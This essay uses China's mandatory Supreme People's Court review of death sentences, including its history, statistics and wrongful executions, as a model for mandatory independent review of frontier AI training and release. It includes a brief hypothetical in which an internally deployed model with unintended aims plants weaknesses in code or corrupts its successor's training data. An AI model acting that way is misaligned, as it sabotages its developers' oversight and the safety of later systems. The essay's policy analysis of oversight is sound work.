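# China's automatic Supreme Court review of death sentences as a template for reviewing irreversible AI deployments

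## The court review and the proposal for AI

No court in China may carry out an execution until the Supreme People's Court, the country's highest court, has approved the death sentence. It does this in a separate procedure, the death penalty review, whether or not the defendant appeals. This is a mandatory review, meaning that it starts by law and the party under review cannot waive it. Several writers and legislators want a similar review for artificial intelligence, in which an outside body would have to agree before a company trains or releases its most capable models. Courts and AI companies have little in common otherwise, but executions and some actions by AI companies cannot be undone, so it is reasonable to ask what can be learned from the Chinese review about the proposed one.

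### China's rule

China's Criminal Procedure Law, which appears in English in China Daily's *Decision of the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress* (2018), requires the Supreme People's Court to approve every death sentence for immediate execution before it takes legal effect. Three judges approve or disapprove the sentence, and disapproval leads to a retrial or a new sentence. A suspended death sentence, which carries a two-year reprieve and normally becomes imprisonment, needs approval only from a provincial high court. The Supreme People's Court has reviewed every death sentence for immediate execution since 1 January 2007. Minas, in *Kill Fewer, Kill Carefully*, sees the 2007 reform as a dramatic strengthening of procedural justice, but not as a move towards abolition. The legislature last amended the law in 2018 and planned to take up a further revision in 2026, according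 to NPC Observer's *Criminal Procedure Law of the People's Republic of China*.

For most defendants, the Supreme People's Court's review is a third examination of the case, added to the ordinary appeal. An intermediate court tries the case. The defendant can then appeal to the provincial high court, which must hold a hearing and review the facts and the law in full, including points the defendant did not raise. In other criminal cases the process would end there. *Criminal Procedure Law of China (2018)* (2018), a translation on China Justice Observer, states in Article 10 that the second court's judgment is final. Dui Hua, a US-based human rights foundation that logs Chinese executions, examined review decisions on 93 people that appeared online in February 2024. All but one had appealed, and every appeal had failed. Even when a defendant does not appeal, the high court normally reviews the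 case before sending it to the Supreme People's Court.

A third reviewer sees only cases that two courts have already let through, so its value to anyone borrowing the design lies in catching what both missed. In the batch of 93, the Supreme People's Court approved 77 sentences and disapproved 16, or about one in six. In an older set of 261 reviews from 2015 to 2019, Dui Hua counted roughly nine approvals in ten. Neither set is a random sample, since outsiders see only the decisions that somebody chose to make public. A disapproval also need not mean that the judges found a factual error. One man had killed his neighbour, and the court disapproved his sentence because the crime grew out of a civil dispute and he had surrendered to the police. One in six therefore probably overstates how often the court caught a factual error in these cases, though it is hard to know by how much.

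The procedure might carry over to AI, and one can study it while opposing all executions in China. But the judges who carry it out are not independent. Article 5 of the law protects the courts from interference by administrative organs, public organisations and individuals, but it does not mention the Communist Party, which leads the courts. In 2020 Dui Hua suspected that a provincial high court was delaying its decision on the appeal of Robert Schellenberg, a Canadian sentenced to death for drug trafficking, to gain leverage in the case of Meng Wanzhou, a Huawei executive whom Canada had arrested. A reviewer of AI deployments might similarly answer to the company under review, or to a government that badly wants that company to win.

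### How a frontier model comes about

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, puts the cut-off at performance no more than a year behind the best. The developer is the company that trains and releases the model.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, describes the stages of building an AI system. The developer first gathers and cleans very large amounts of text, images and other data. In pre-training, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips run for weeks or months while an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. In post-training, the developer refines the model, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer, and alternates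 this with tests until the model meets its specifications. The developer then adds filters, a chat window and other surrounding software. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. By the time anyone can test the finished model, the developer has spent much of that money and has a strong reason to want the model approved.

The developer's staff may use the model long before the public sees it. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, describe developers that use highly capable models to do AI research, generate training data and evaluate other models, all with limited outside oversight. They quote Anthropic's statement that its Mythos model was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development". If a model used in these ways had aims its makers did not intend,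 it could plant weaknesses in code or corrupt its successor's training data. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) calls internal use "upstream" of release, because how a company uses its models internally shapes which models exist later. A review that began only at launch would therefore come after some important steps.

A developer can release a model in two main ways. In a hosted release, the developer keeps the model on computers it owns or rents and lets people use it through a website or their own software, so it can fix the model for everyone at once or withdraw it. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights, and anyone can download, change and run them.

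A developer usually decides alone when to take each of these steps. For example, under Amazon's safety framework, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reproduces in part, everyone involved in the decision works for Amazon. One team tests the model for dangerous capabilities, and senior leadership reviews the safeguards and makes the "go/no-go decision".

The United States has begun to introduce outside review of AI models, mostly through voluntary commitments. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) describes a presidential order under which developers could give security agencies early access to their most cyber-capable systems. The order gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch. The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but had not published it by 10 September,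 according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In December six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

But the official papers may understate the government's role. Hashim, Irwin and Ford write in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require approval before a release, would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. If they are right, the largest American developers do not decide alone, even though no statute obliges them to wait. Most other countries are no further along. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance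 2026* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements on measures such as the capacity to control deployment.

The proposals go further than the promises. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes introducing regulation in stages. Developers would first notify the government of large training runs, then submit a risk assessment that independent assessors could check. Eventually, each run would need a regulator's approval in advance, as rocket launches already do, and the developer would have to satisfy the regulator that the risk was low enough. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before both internal and external use. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of three current proposals, none of which is law yet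 and all of which would let the government block a dangerous model.

### Two ways of being wrong

A step is irreversible if nobody can restore the earlier situation, whatever they learn later. A court that discovers its mistake before an execution can stop it, but afterwards it can only clear the person's name and compensate the family. Releasing a model's weights openly is also irreversible. Once users have downloaded the weights, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) explains, they can copy, modify and redistribute the model where the developer can neither see nor stop them. Websites can remove their own copies, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that this deters many casual users, but a determined person will still find one. Steps in AI development vary considerably in how reversible they are, and a hosted release is easier to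 reverse than an open one.

A false approval allows a step that the reviewer should have stopped. The Supreme People's Court makes this error if it approves a man's execution for a murder someone else committed. A reviewer of AI would make it by clearing the open-weight release of a model that then helps somebody build a biological weapon. A false refusal stops a step that the reviewer should have allowed. The court would make this error if it rejected a lawful death sentence supported by sound evidence, and the victim's family would then have to sit through a second trial. A reviewer of AI might make it by blocking a harmless model that would have been useful to hospitals.

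Calling an approval or a refusal false presupposes a standard. The court's standard is Chinese law, though a reader who rejects capital punishment will consider every approval false and no refusal false. AI has no agreed standard of acceptable risk yet, so people could argue for years over whether a particular release was a false approval.

Any review of this type is also lopsided, because the reviewer sees only the steps that somebody else wants to take. The death penalty review never receives the case of a murderer whom a trial court wrongly spared, and a reviewer of AI would never hear of a good model that a nervous developer decided not to release. The review can therefore remove false approvals, but it cannot correct other people's false refusals, and it will add some false refusals of its own.

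### The question in a form one could test

Would a mandatory independent review lower the rate of catastrophic false approvals enough to justify its delays and false refusals? The World Internet Conference's definition of "catastrophic", used here, covers major consequences that are widespread and difficult to reverse.

A crude model shows what one would have to know. Take the steps that developers have already decided on. Let p be the share of them that would end in catastrophe, c the share of those that the reviewer stops, and f the share of harmless steps that the reviewer stops by mistake. Let H be the harm of one catastrophe, R the cost of one false refusal, and D the average cost of delay per step. Then the review is worth having if

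p × c × H > (1 − p) × f × R + D

As an invented example, suppose 1,000 steps come up for review and 10 of them are dangerous. The reviewer stops 3 of the 10, along with 5% of the other 990, or about 50 harmless steps. All 1,000 have to wait. For each catastrophe averted, about 16 harmless steps are refused and about 330 steps are delayed. That is a small burden if the catastrophe is a pandemic, which is why the proposal appeals to people who take such outcomes seriously. But the result depends heavily on p, the share of steps that are dangerous (here 1%), and c, the share of those that the reviewer stops (here 30%), and nobody has measured either. If the reviewer tends to miss whatever the developer missed, c falls towards zero, and the refusals and delays prevent almost nothing. One could estimate c by giving reviewers models with dangerous abilities planted in them and counting how many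 they catch. There is no comparable way to estimate p, because it concerns events that have mostly not happened.

Several features of a review determine how large these quantities are. One is the trigger. In China a death sentence triggers review, and it is clear when a court has passed one, but for AI someone would have to define which training runs and releases count. The reviewer's independence also matters. The Supreme People's Court ranks above the courts it checks and does not depend on them for income, while under the December pledges each American developer will hire its own auditor. A third feature is the evidence. The judges must question the defendant in person, whereas a reviewer of AI would have to rely on tests of the model, many of which the developer may have designed and run. The last is what the reviewer can decide. The court's disapproval binds the lower court, but the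 30-day window of June 2026 let the government look without giving it any equivalent of a disapproval.

The last is the effect of delay, where the two settings seem to differ most. In Dui Hua's batch of 93, the median review took 390 days. That wait is hard for a prisoner in a detention centre, but someone may discover an error during it, and the case against him does not go out of date. If its competitors kept working, a model that was the best in the world when it entered a review of that length would come out more than a year behind them. By the definition in *Frontier AI Auditing*, it would no longer be a frontier model.

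## How a death sentence in China reaches an execution order

In a death penalty review, three judges in Beijing mostly read a file compiled by the police, prosecutors and lower courts. One of them also questions the defendant, sometimes by video. The Criminal Procedure Law covers the review in six short articles, numbered 246 to 251 since 2018. Older works cite different numbers. The rule on disapprovals, now Article 250, was Article 239 after the 2012 amendment. It is harder to find out what the judges do in practice, because the court publishes few of its rulings and gives little reasoning in them. Smith (2020), in *The Contradictions of Chinese Capital Punishment*, pieced together their working methods from press reports, official profiles and more than 70 interviews with judges, lawyers and others in the system.

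### From the trial to Beijing

Suppose prosecutors charge a man with murder. Because the crime can carry the death penalty, an intermediate court, one level below the provincial high court, holds the trial. If he has no lawyer, a legal aid agency must appoint one (Article 35 in China Justice Observer's translation of the law). If the court sentences him to death, he has ten days to appeal, in writing or orally, and his lawyer or a close relative can appeal for him with his consent. No court can give him a heavier sentence if he appeals.

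The high court then has two months to decide. It can extend this by another two months, but any longer extension needs the Supreme People's Court's approval. It can uphold the sentence, change it, or send the case back for retrial if the facts are unclear, and it can order such a retrial only once. The law, as published by China Daily, sets no comparable deadline for the Supreme People's Court's review.

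Formally, a small panel of judges decides the case at each level. According to Smith, a death sentence almost certainly also goes through the court's adjudication committee, which includes senior figures from the court and the local Communist Party. This typically happens at both the intermediate and the high court, so many officials have a stake in a case by the time it reaches Beijing.

A sentence of life imprisonment would take effect at this point. When the sentence is death, the courts send the case up for review without waiting for a request or an instruction from above, according to *死刑复核程序概述*, a Sun Yat-sen University course text on the procedure. Rules that the Supreme People's Court issued in December 2012, translated by Dui Hua, gave the high court ten days after its ruling to send the case up. Some details of those rules may have changed since.

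### If the defendant does not appeal

If the defendant does not appeal within ten days, there is no appeal hearing, but the high court still reviews the sentence and, under the 2012 rules, must question the defendant. If the high court disagrees with the sentence, it can try the case itself or order a retrial. If it agrees, it must submit the case to the Supreme People's Court.

A few cases get less scrutiny. When a crime matters to a whole province, the high court can try the case. If the defendant does not appeal, the Supreme People's Court is the only other court that examines the case before the execution.

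In August 2010 the Supreme People's Court and the Supreme People's Procuratorate, the national prosecution office, restricted when defendants could withdraw an appeal. According to a newspaper report of the time, reproduced in Hands Off Cain's *CHINA*, a defendant sentenced to death could no longer withdraw an appeal once the higher court had accepted it. Some provincial courts had been allowing withdrawals and others had not, and the Supreme People's Court wanted a single rule. It reasoned that anyone who had appealed must have had doubts about the first trial, so the second should go ahead. A Beijing lawyer, Che Xingyi, gave another reason: in some cases police officers and judges were threatening defendants because they feared punishment if a higher court found their mistakes.

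Che's point is a good argument for mandatory review in general. If the person a check protects can waive it, the people it might embarrass have a reason to make him waive it. The argument applies only partly to AI, because the developer's decision would be the one under review, which makes the developer more like the lower court than the defendant. An AI review also has no obvious counterpart to the defendant, who has the strongest motive to find a flaw in the decision.

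### The judges and the file

The judges work in an unmarked ten-storey building in central Beijing, guarded by armed police. Dui Hua's *Deciding Death* (2014), a summary of a feature in the Chinese newspaper Southern Weekly, put the staff at more than 300, in five divisions. Four of these split most of the country by province, and each also specialises in certain crimes, such as drug offences or organised crime. The second division is smaller and takes the politically sensitive cases, including those involving officials, foreigners, state security or Xinjiang.

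On each panel, a lead judge reads the file, deals with the lower courts and writes a report with a recommendation. The report can run from a dozen pages to a few hundred. Accounts differ on what the other two judges do. In Dui Hua's summary, each reads the file and writes a separate report before the three meet. In Smith's account, they review the lead judge's report and may write their own. Smith also cites research finding that in ordinary Chinese trial courts, the other panel members show little engagement and go along with the lead judge.

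It matters which account is closer to the truth, because three judges who have each read the evidence are more likely to catch a mistake than one who has read it and two who only co-sign. The workload gives some reason to doubt that all three read it. An official profile credited the head of one division with reviewing more than 700 files in a year, or almost three per working day. He presumably read many of them as a supervisor, after other judges had done the detailed work. But a file can fill dozens or even hundreds of volumes, and nobody can read much of a file that long in a few hours.

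The 2012 rules required the lower court to send the reviewing judges the complete case file, all the evidence and a summary report. The report had to cover how the police solved the case, what each side had argued, what each court had found and whether the case had caused a public stir. The judges also get an internal file of police and prosecution material that the defence never sees. Outside reviewers rarely get this much access, and it is one of the stronger features of the Chinese design.

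The case file comes from the people whose work is under review. In *我国死刑复核法律援助制度的发展与重构*, a study of legal aid in the review, law professor 冀 argues that police and prosecutors have spent a long time arranging the file, and two courts have then checked it, so a judge who only reads it will rarely find anything that favours the defendant. This seems right, but how serious the problem is depends on how often the judges look beyond the file.

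The Supreme People's Court panel examines facts as well as law, and it can ask the lower courts, prosecutors or police for more evidence. Smith contrasts this with the US Supreme Court, which generally confines itself to questions of law on the existing record. Under the 2012 rules, the Chinese judges had to check, among other things, the defendant's age and mental capacity, whether the evidence was reliable and sufficient, whether the earlier courts had followed proper procedure, and whether it was necessary to execute the defendant immediately.

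Sometimes this turns up a basic error. One judge noticed that a defendant had given his birth date by the lunar calendar. The man had been under 18 at the time of the crime, so the law did not allow his execution. The defence had not raised the point. Another judge saw that two courts had ignored drops of blood that might have come from a second attacker, and recommended a retrial. Both stories come from official accounts, which the court has reason to make flattering. Smith notes that such accounts never describe a defendant who turned out to be innocent.

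A better indication comes from a senior member of the court, who disclosed that it asked for additional evidence in 39% of capital cases in 2013. This makes it unlikely that the judges simply approve every sentence they receive. The figure is not an error rate, though, because a request may only fill a gap in the paperwork, and it does not show how often the new evidence changed the result. The requests probably affect lower courts too, since a court that expects them has a reason to prepare its next case more carefully. Smith estimates that the average intermediate court received at least a couple of requests that year, if China executed a few thousand people.

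The court must also question the defendant, a duty the legislature added in 2012. Some judges make several trips to settle a minor point of evidence. But lawyers and court staff told Smith that the meetings typically last less than an hour and consist of basic questions such as "did you do this?". One lawyer described judges who saw 20 or 30 defendants within a few days. Someone present at another meeting recalled that the judge kept asking such questions even though the prisoner seemed mentally unstable.

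Video makes the meetings cheaper, which matters when a prisoner is more than a day's travel from Beijing. But one judge pointed out that lower-court staff sit with the prisoner during video meetings and may influence what he says. On in-person visits, this judge would begin by sending the staff out of the room.

Dui Hua reports that a draft of the 2012 rules required an in-person meeting unless the facts were clear and the evidence sufficient, but the final version left the choice to the court. An official said at the time that the court generally used video when the facts were clear, the earlier courts and its own panel all agreed, and the defence had not disputed the evidence. This is a sensible way to ration effort if disagreement is a good sign of error, but it means the judges look least closely at cases in which everybody has made the same mistake.

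### How the panel decides

The panel decides by majority and records any dissent. Its decision goes to the head of the division and a vice-president of the court, and the president must sign any decision to execute. When the judges cannot agree, or a superior sees a problem, the case may go to a council of the division's chief judges or to the court's adjudication committee.

Southern Weekly stressed that these bodies only advise and that the three judges have the final say. One of its own examples makes this hard to believe. After a court sentenced Li Yan to death for murdering her abusive husband, it was the adjudication committee that concluded, relatively early, that she did not have to be executed immediately. The husband's relatives protested outside local courts, and the Supreme People's Court delayed its decision until the family could accept the outcome.

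Relatives can also push a case toward execution. One of Smith's interviewees described a man who had abused his wife for years and then killed her. The court's guidelines advised against immediate execution in domestic killings, but the victim's sister said she would raise the couple's orphaned child only if the husband died, and the judges approved the sentence. This looks like a false approval under the court's own policy, but more evidence would not have prevented it, because the judges understood the case and made an exception out of concern for the child.

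### Lawyers and prosecutors

Every defendant has a right to a lawyer at a capital trial and on appeal, at public expense if necessary. Until 2022, nobody had to provide one for the Supreme Court's review. Defendants who could pay hired their own lawyer, who could submit a written opinion and ask to meet the judges. Many judges thought little of these opinions. One told Smith about a meeting where colleagues had discussed the prosecutors' position but not the defence lawyer's. When the judge asked why, they replied that the lawyer's opinion, which was less than 1,000 characters long, contained nothing worth discussing. Smith suspects that judges don't object to lawyers in principle and mostly want fewer meetings.

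The Legal Aid Law, in force since 1 January 2022, entitles a defendant to a free lawyer during the review if he applies for one. Provisional rules that took effect the same month give the Ministry of Justice's legal aid centre three days to appoint a lawyer with at least three years' experience of criminal defence. 冀 welcomes this as a breakthrough but sees several gaps. The three years could consist entirely of petty cases. Officials must tell defendants about the right, but some defendants may never hear of it, and the law does not invalidate a ruling if the court failed to provide the lawyer.

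冀 collected 300 review rulings published between 2018 and 2021 to see how much judges listened to lawyers before the change. Only 34 mentioned hearing the defence lawyer's opinion. 冀 concludes that judges heard no lawyer in the other 89% of cases. That may go too far, because such brief rulings could easily leave out a meeting that took place. The new rules require each ruling to name the lawyer and describe the defence's argument, so the same count would be more informative today.

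冀 would go further and make the review close to a third trial, held by video link with both sides present, starting with cases in which the defendant disputes the facts. There may be few such cases. An earlier study that 冀 cites found that about 82% of defendants in approved cases had appealed, but only about 8% of those who appealed contested the facts. If that is typical, most reviews concern whether the defendant should die for the crime rather than whether he committed it.

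China's top prosecuting body, the Supreme People's Procuratorate, may also give the court its opinion, and the court must inform it of the result. According to Smith's interviewees, in practice it stays out of routine cases and typically intervenes only when the court has decided not to approve an execution. 冀 adds that prosecutors can attend the adjudication committee's discussion and present evidence there, which the defence cannot. So when prosecutors take part, they are usually arguing for the execution, and the defendant may have nobody there to answer them.

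### From the ruling to the execution

If the lower court got a minor detail wrong or cited the wrong provision, the judges can correct the error and still approve the sentence. Under the 2012 rules, they had to disapprove a sentence if the evidence was insufficient, if important new evidence had emerged, if the crime did not legally warrant death, or if the lower court had broken procedure in a way that might have made the trial unfair. When several people faced execution in one case and the evidence against any of them was inadequate, the judges had to disapprove all the sentences. The rule on procedure seems to matter less than it should, since Smith knew of no case in which the court had refused to approve a sentence simply because officials had violated the defendant's rights.

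After a disapproval, the Supreme People's Court can impose a new sentence itself, but it usually orders a retrial. Different judges normally hear the retrial, although the original judges may keep the case if they got the facts right and only the punishment was wrong. The Supreme People's Court reportedly tells the retrial judges what the error was and what the correct judgment would be. One insider said that the high court must then change the verdict, "100 percent". That is probably an overstatement, since Smith also refers to well-known cases that went back and forth because lower courts resisted. But the Supreme People's Court must review any new death sentence, so a lower court that resists can prolong a case but cannot execute anyone without approval.

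If the judges approve, the president of the Supreme People's Court signs an execution order, and the lower court that receives it has seven days to carry it out. The family can still petition for a retrial, but a petition does not suspend the execution. The lower court must halt it and report to Beijing in three situations:

- it discovers that the judgment may contain an error;
- the prisoner exposes a major crime or performs some other important service that might justify a lighter sentence;
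- the prisoner is pregnant.

If the prisoner is pregnant, the Supreme People's Court must change the sentence. In the other two cases, the execution can go ahead only if the concern no longer applies and the court's president signs a second order. Even at the execution ground, the officer in charge must check the prisoner's identity, ask for any last words and stop if there may have been a mistake. These precautions take little effort and are well worth having, but they depend on somebody noticing a problem within a week and on a lower court, possibly the one that passed the sentence, being willing to report it.

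### Sentences that never reach Beijing

A court can also impose a death sentence suspended for two years. If the prisoner commits no intentional crime in that time, the high court commutes the sentence. If he commits a serious intentional crime, the high court can ask the Supreme People's Court to approve his execution. If he commits a less serious one, the two years start again.

The Supreme People's Court does not review prison terms or acquittals, and it reviews suspended death sentences only if the question of execution comes up in this way. Under the 2012 rules, a high court that reviewed a suspended sentence could not replace it with a heavier penalty. The Supreme People's Court can reopen any final judgment in which it finds a definite error, but this is a separate procedure, and the court is not required to look for such errors.

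This makes the choice between the two kinds of death sentence very important, and money can affect it. Courts encourage the defendant's family to compensate the victim's family in return for a suspended sentence. Smith cites figures from one jurisdiction in 2007 and 2008, where such agreements turned more than half of first-instance death sentences into suspended ones. The judges in Beijing therefore tend to see the cases in which no agreement was possible. Some victims' families refuse any payment because they want an execution, and some defendants presumably cannot afford to pay.

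The suspended sentence may also let a court avoid review of a doubtful conviction. If the court orders a man's execution, the Supreme People's Court will go through the evidence and may send the case back. Judges who doubt his guilt but do not want to acquit him can suspend the sentence instead, and the Supreme People's Court will not see the file. He lives, but he may spend decades in prison for something he did not do. It is hard to know how often this happens. Any review with a threshold, including one for AI deployments, gives people a reason to stay just below it.

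### The revision now before the legislature

On 2 November, the legislature's Standing Committee began considering a 55-article draft of the Criminal Procedure Law revision planned for 2026, according to Xinhua's *China mulls amendments to Criminal Procedure Law to better protect rights* (2026). The draft has since gone out for public comment. The published summaries mention no change to the death penalty review, including the detailed account by 孙, 李 and 刘 (2026), *禁止有罪推定、完善人身强制措施……刑事诉讼法拟作这些修改*, and the main changes reported in CCTV News' *十四届全国人大常委会第二十五次会议 刑事诉讼法修正草案提请初次审议* (2026).

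The draft could still improve the files that reach Beijing. According to 孙 and colleagues, it would give courts an additional ground for calling a witness whose account had changed significantly. If the witness refused to come, the court could not base a conviction on an earlier statement that it could not confirm. The draft would also extend the rules on excluding unlawfully gathered evidence to recordings and electronic data. Since the review relies so heavily on these files, such changes at trial might do more to prevent a wrongful execution than another check at the end.

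In some places, officials have appointed a legal aid lawyer to keep out the one the family had hired. 安 (2026) reports in *刑诉法四修回应“占坑式辩护”，辩护制度如何再完善？* that the draft would also require the appointed lawyer to step aside as soon as the defendant hired his own. One defence lawyer 安 interviewed regretted that some of the draft's provisions use only the word "may", which leaves officials free not to act.

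CCTV News reports that the draft amendment would write the Communist Party's leadership of criminal procedure into the law. This would make explicit an existing limit on the reviewing judges' independence.

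## What changed when the Supreme People's Court lost and regained the review

China's first Criminal Procedure Law, which took effect on 1 January 1980, required every death sentence to go to the Supreme People's Court, but the rule held for only a few months. For the next 26 years provincial high courts approved a large share of executions themselves, including those of some innocent people. The 2007 reform returned this power to the Supreme People's Court. Comparing the years before and after the reform is the closest thing to a test of whether central review works, but it is a poor one because the number of executions is a state secret and other policies changed at around the same time.

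### How the court lost the review

Crime rose sharply after Mao Zedong's death in 1976, trial courts passed more death sentences, and the Supreme People's Court did not have the staff to review them all. Within months of the new law, the legislature's Standing Committee let the court delegate approval of death sentences for murder, arson, robbery, rape and other serious crimes to the provincial high courts for the rest of 1980. In June 1981, as Minas recounts, the Standing Committee extended this arrangement to the end of 1983. The Supreme People's Court still reviewed death sentences for corruption and "counterrevolutionary" crime, and the high courts had to send it their records and monthly totals.

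In August 1983 the leadership launched the first "strike hard" campaign, a drive to punish crime quickly and severely. By one estimate, the authorities executed 5,000 people in its first three months. The legislature then made the delegation permanent, with a clause that let the Supreme People's Court delegate approval of death sentences "when necessary" for murder, rape, robbery, causing explosions and other serious threats to public order. *Law Amended To Require SPC Approval of All Death Sentences* (2006), by the CECC, a US government commission that monitors human rights in China, reproduces the clause. A law professor later remarked that nobody had expected a decision made for one year to last more than twenty.

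The court also gave up its review of drug cases in some provinces, starting with Yunnan in 1991 and Guangdong in 1993. In 1996 and 1997 the legislature restated in two national laws that the Supreme People's Court must approve all death sentences. The court ordered the existing division of work to continue, and the courts went without the required central review for almost ten years.

Xiao Shengxi, a Chinese scholar whom Minas quotes, described a pattern in 1989 in which the Supreme People's Court reviews capital cases when crime is low, and the provinces take over when crime and death sentences increase so that punishment is not delayed. The campaigns brought quotas and hurried trials, so an extra check for errors was probably most useful in the years when the court was not making it. A mandatory review of AI models might come under similar pressure if the number of models rose quickly or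 a government believed it was in a race. An exception for cases of necessity would make it easy to give in to that pressure.

The provincial high courts still formally reviewed death sentences, but they also heard the defendants' appeals and typically handled both together. A 2005 editorial in the newspaper Southern Daily, which CECC cites, argued that this made the review meaningless. Judges who have just rejected an appeal have already decided that the conviction and sentence are right, so asking them to approve the sentence adds nothing. Local governments also controlled the high courts' funding and staffing, which made it harder for those courts to refuse officials who wanted a quick execution.

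The high courts did not approve every death sentence, however. In October 2005 Xiao Yang, then president of the Supreme People's Court, reported that they had commuted 38% of death sentences since 2003 and sent back another 4%, according to CECC's *SPC Incorporates Reform of Death Penalty Review into New Five Year Program* (2006). The Supreme People's Court had commuted 22% and sent back 7% of the cases it still reviewed. The high courts therefore spared a larger share of defendants, though the two sets of cases involved different crimes. The high courts combined the review with the appeal, so their figures probably reflect mainly the effect of appeals. Defendants lost a further review by judges who had not already ruled on their case.

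### Two wrongful executions

In August 1994 someone found a woman's decomposed body in a cornfield near Shijiazhuang, in Hebei province. Police suspected Nie Shubin, who worked at a nearby factory, because unnamed witnesses said he often followed women on a mountain bike. He confessed on his sixth day in custody. *Nie Shubin Rape and Murder Case (聂树斌故意杀人、强奸案)*, a case record from New York University's US-Asia Law Institute, cites his lawyer and an officer from the same police station, who both said police had beaten him. Nobody had seen the crime, and nobody did a DNA test. The court-appointed trial lawyer did not claim Nie was innocent, but asked for a lighter sentence because he had no criminal record and had shown remorse.

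The intermediate court sentenced Nie to death on 15 March 1995. The Hebei High Court upheld the sentence on 25 April, and the authorities executed him two days later, when he was 20. Murder and rape both fell under the delegation, so the court that rejected his appeal also had the power to approve his execution. Any separate review in those two days must have been brief.

The case of Huugjilt, an 18-year-old in Inner Mongolia, went even faster. He and a colleague found a woman's body in a public toilet in Hohhot in April 1996. Forty-four days later, on 23 May, a court convicted him of raping and murdering her, and the authorities executed him on 10 June, according to Shine's *Teenager executed in 1996 found innocent*. The whole case took 62 days. His alleged crimes also fell under the delegation, so the Inner Mongolia High Court could approve the sentence without sending the case to the Supreme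 People's Court.

In 2005 a different man confessed to each of these murders. The regional Communist Party committee that oversees law enforcement concluded in August 2006 that Huugjilt's conviction was wrong, according to USALI's *Huge Jiletu Rape and Murder Case (呼格吉勒图强奸、故意杀人案)*, but the Inner Mongolia High Court did not acquit him until December 2014. The Hebei High Court promised to look into Nie's case but made little progress for nine years, according to South China Morning Post's *Man executed for rape, murder 21 years ago cleared*. The Supreme People's Court eventually gave the file to the high court of another province, Shandong, which found the evidence insufficient. On 2 December 2016 the Supreme People's Court acquitted Nie. It relied on the principle of no punishment in doubtful cases (Cao, 2016, *Top court explains pardoning of Nie Shubin*), so it did not have to decide who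 had killed the woman.

A review in Beijing would have had a fair chance of saving Nie. The forensic and crime scene reports lacked the witness signatures that the law required, and a judge who read the file carefully could have noticed this. But the file would not have included any record of a beating, and nobody was pointing out the gaps, since the defence lawyer had effectively conceded Nie's guilt. The Supreme People's Court also took part in the campaigns. In May 1996, the month of Huugjilt's trial, it called for courts to use the death penalty more widely, regardless of extenuating circumstances. A central review in those years might have been almost as hasty as the provincial one.

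Between August 2006 and March 2007, the law professor He Jiahong surveyed 1,715 legal professionals about the causes of wrongful convictions. According to Smith, 63% of them blamed officials' lack of professionalism, 50% blamed interference by superiors, and 45% blamed investigators who bent the law or tortured suspects. A reviewer outside the province can resist interference by local superiors, but can do much less about torture unless the suspect's injuries or later statements leave some trace in the file.

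### The return of the power

Several more cases came to light in 2005. The authorities had executed Teng Xingshan in 1989 after a court convicted him of killing a young woman. The woman returned to her village alive in 1993, but officials did not admit the mistake for another 12 years. She Xianglin had spent 11 years in prison for murdering his wife when she also turned up alive.

In October 2005 Xiao Yang announced that the Supreme People's Court would take back the review. The legislature's Standing Committee changed the law a year later, and the court cancelled all its delegations with effect from 1 January 2007. The court expanded from two criminal divisions to five and recruited judges from lower courts and law schools to handle the work. Xiao said the change would separate the review from the appeal and give defendants one more chance to have their opinions heard.

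### How much executions fell

The court announced that death sentences had fallen by 30% in 2007. Minas cites another official figure of 33% and an estimate by Dui Hua that there were 25% to 30% fewer executions than in 2006. Amnesty International counted at least 470 executions in 2007, down from an estimated 1,010 the year before, according to Taipei Times. That is a fall of more than half, but Amnesty can only count the executions it hears about. Smith cites a larger decline over a longer period, from an estimated 15,000 or more executions a year at the turn of the century to a few thousand by about 2020.

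The court's refusals alone cannot explain a 30% fall in executions. Suppose 100 death sentences from the lower courts led to executions in 2006, and those courts sent 100 similar sentences to Beijing in 2007. The Supreme People's Court disapproved about 15% that year, so even if all 15 defendants escaped execution, executions would have fallen by only 15%. For a 30% fall, the lower courts would have had to send up only about 82 sentences. They may have sent fewer because they expected the court to check their work, in which case the reform caused that drop too, or because sentencing policy was changing anyway.

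Some of the first-year fall may also have been delay. A new stage that takes several months pushes some executions into the following year, and the court seems to have started slowly. In March 2007 one of its judges said that it had approved four death sentences since January. (Amnesty responded with evidence of at least 13 other executions in that period without the court's approval, though those cases may have begun before the change.) If the average review took six months, the delay alone could have cut executions in 2007 by more than 30%. The long decline is therefore better evidence than the first-year fall, because a backlog could not have kept executions low a decade later.

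But other policies also favored fewer death sentences, and some of them began before the court regained the review. A former vice-president of the court said that death sentences had already reached a record low in 2006. From the early 2000s, the court encouraged judges to suspend death sentences instead of ordering immediate execution. Since it could not change the law, it circulated minutes of judicial conferences, which judges treated as guidance. In 2008, for example, minutes from a conference in Dalian listed mitigating factors for judges to consider when sentencing people for transporting drugs. Courts also encouraged families to settle through compensation, and some scholars point to a fall in crime.

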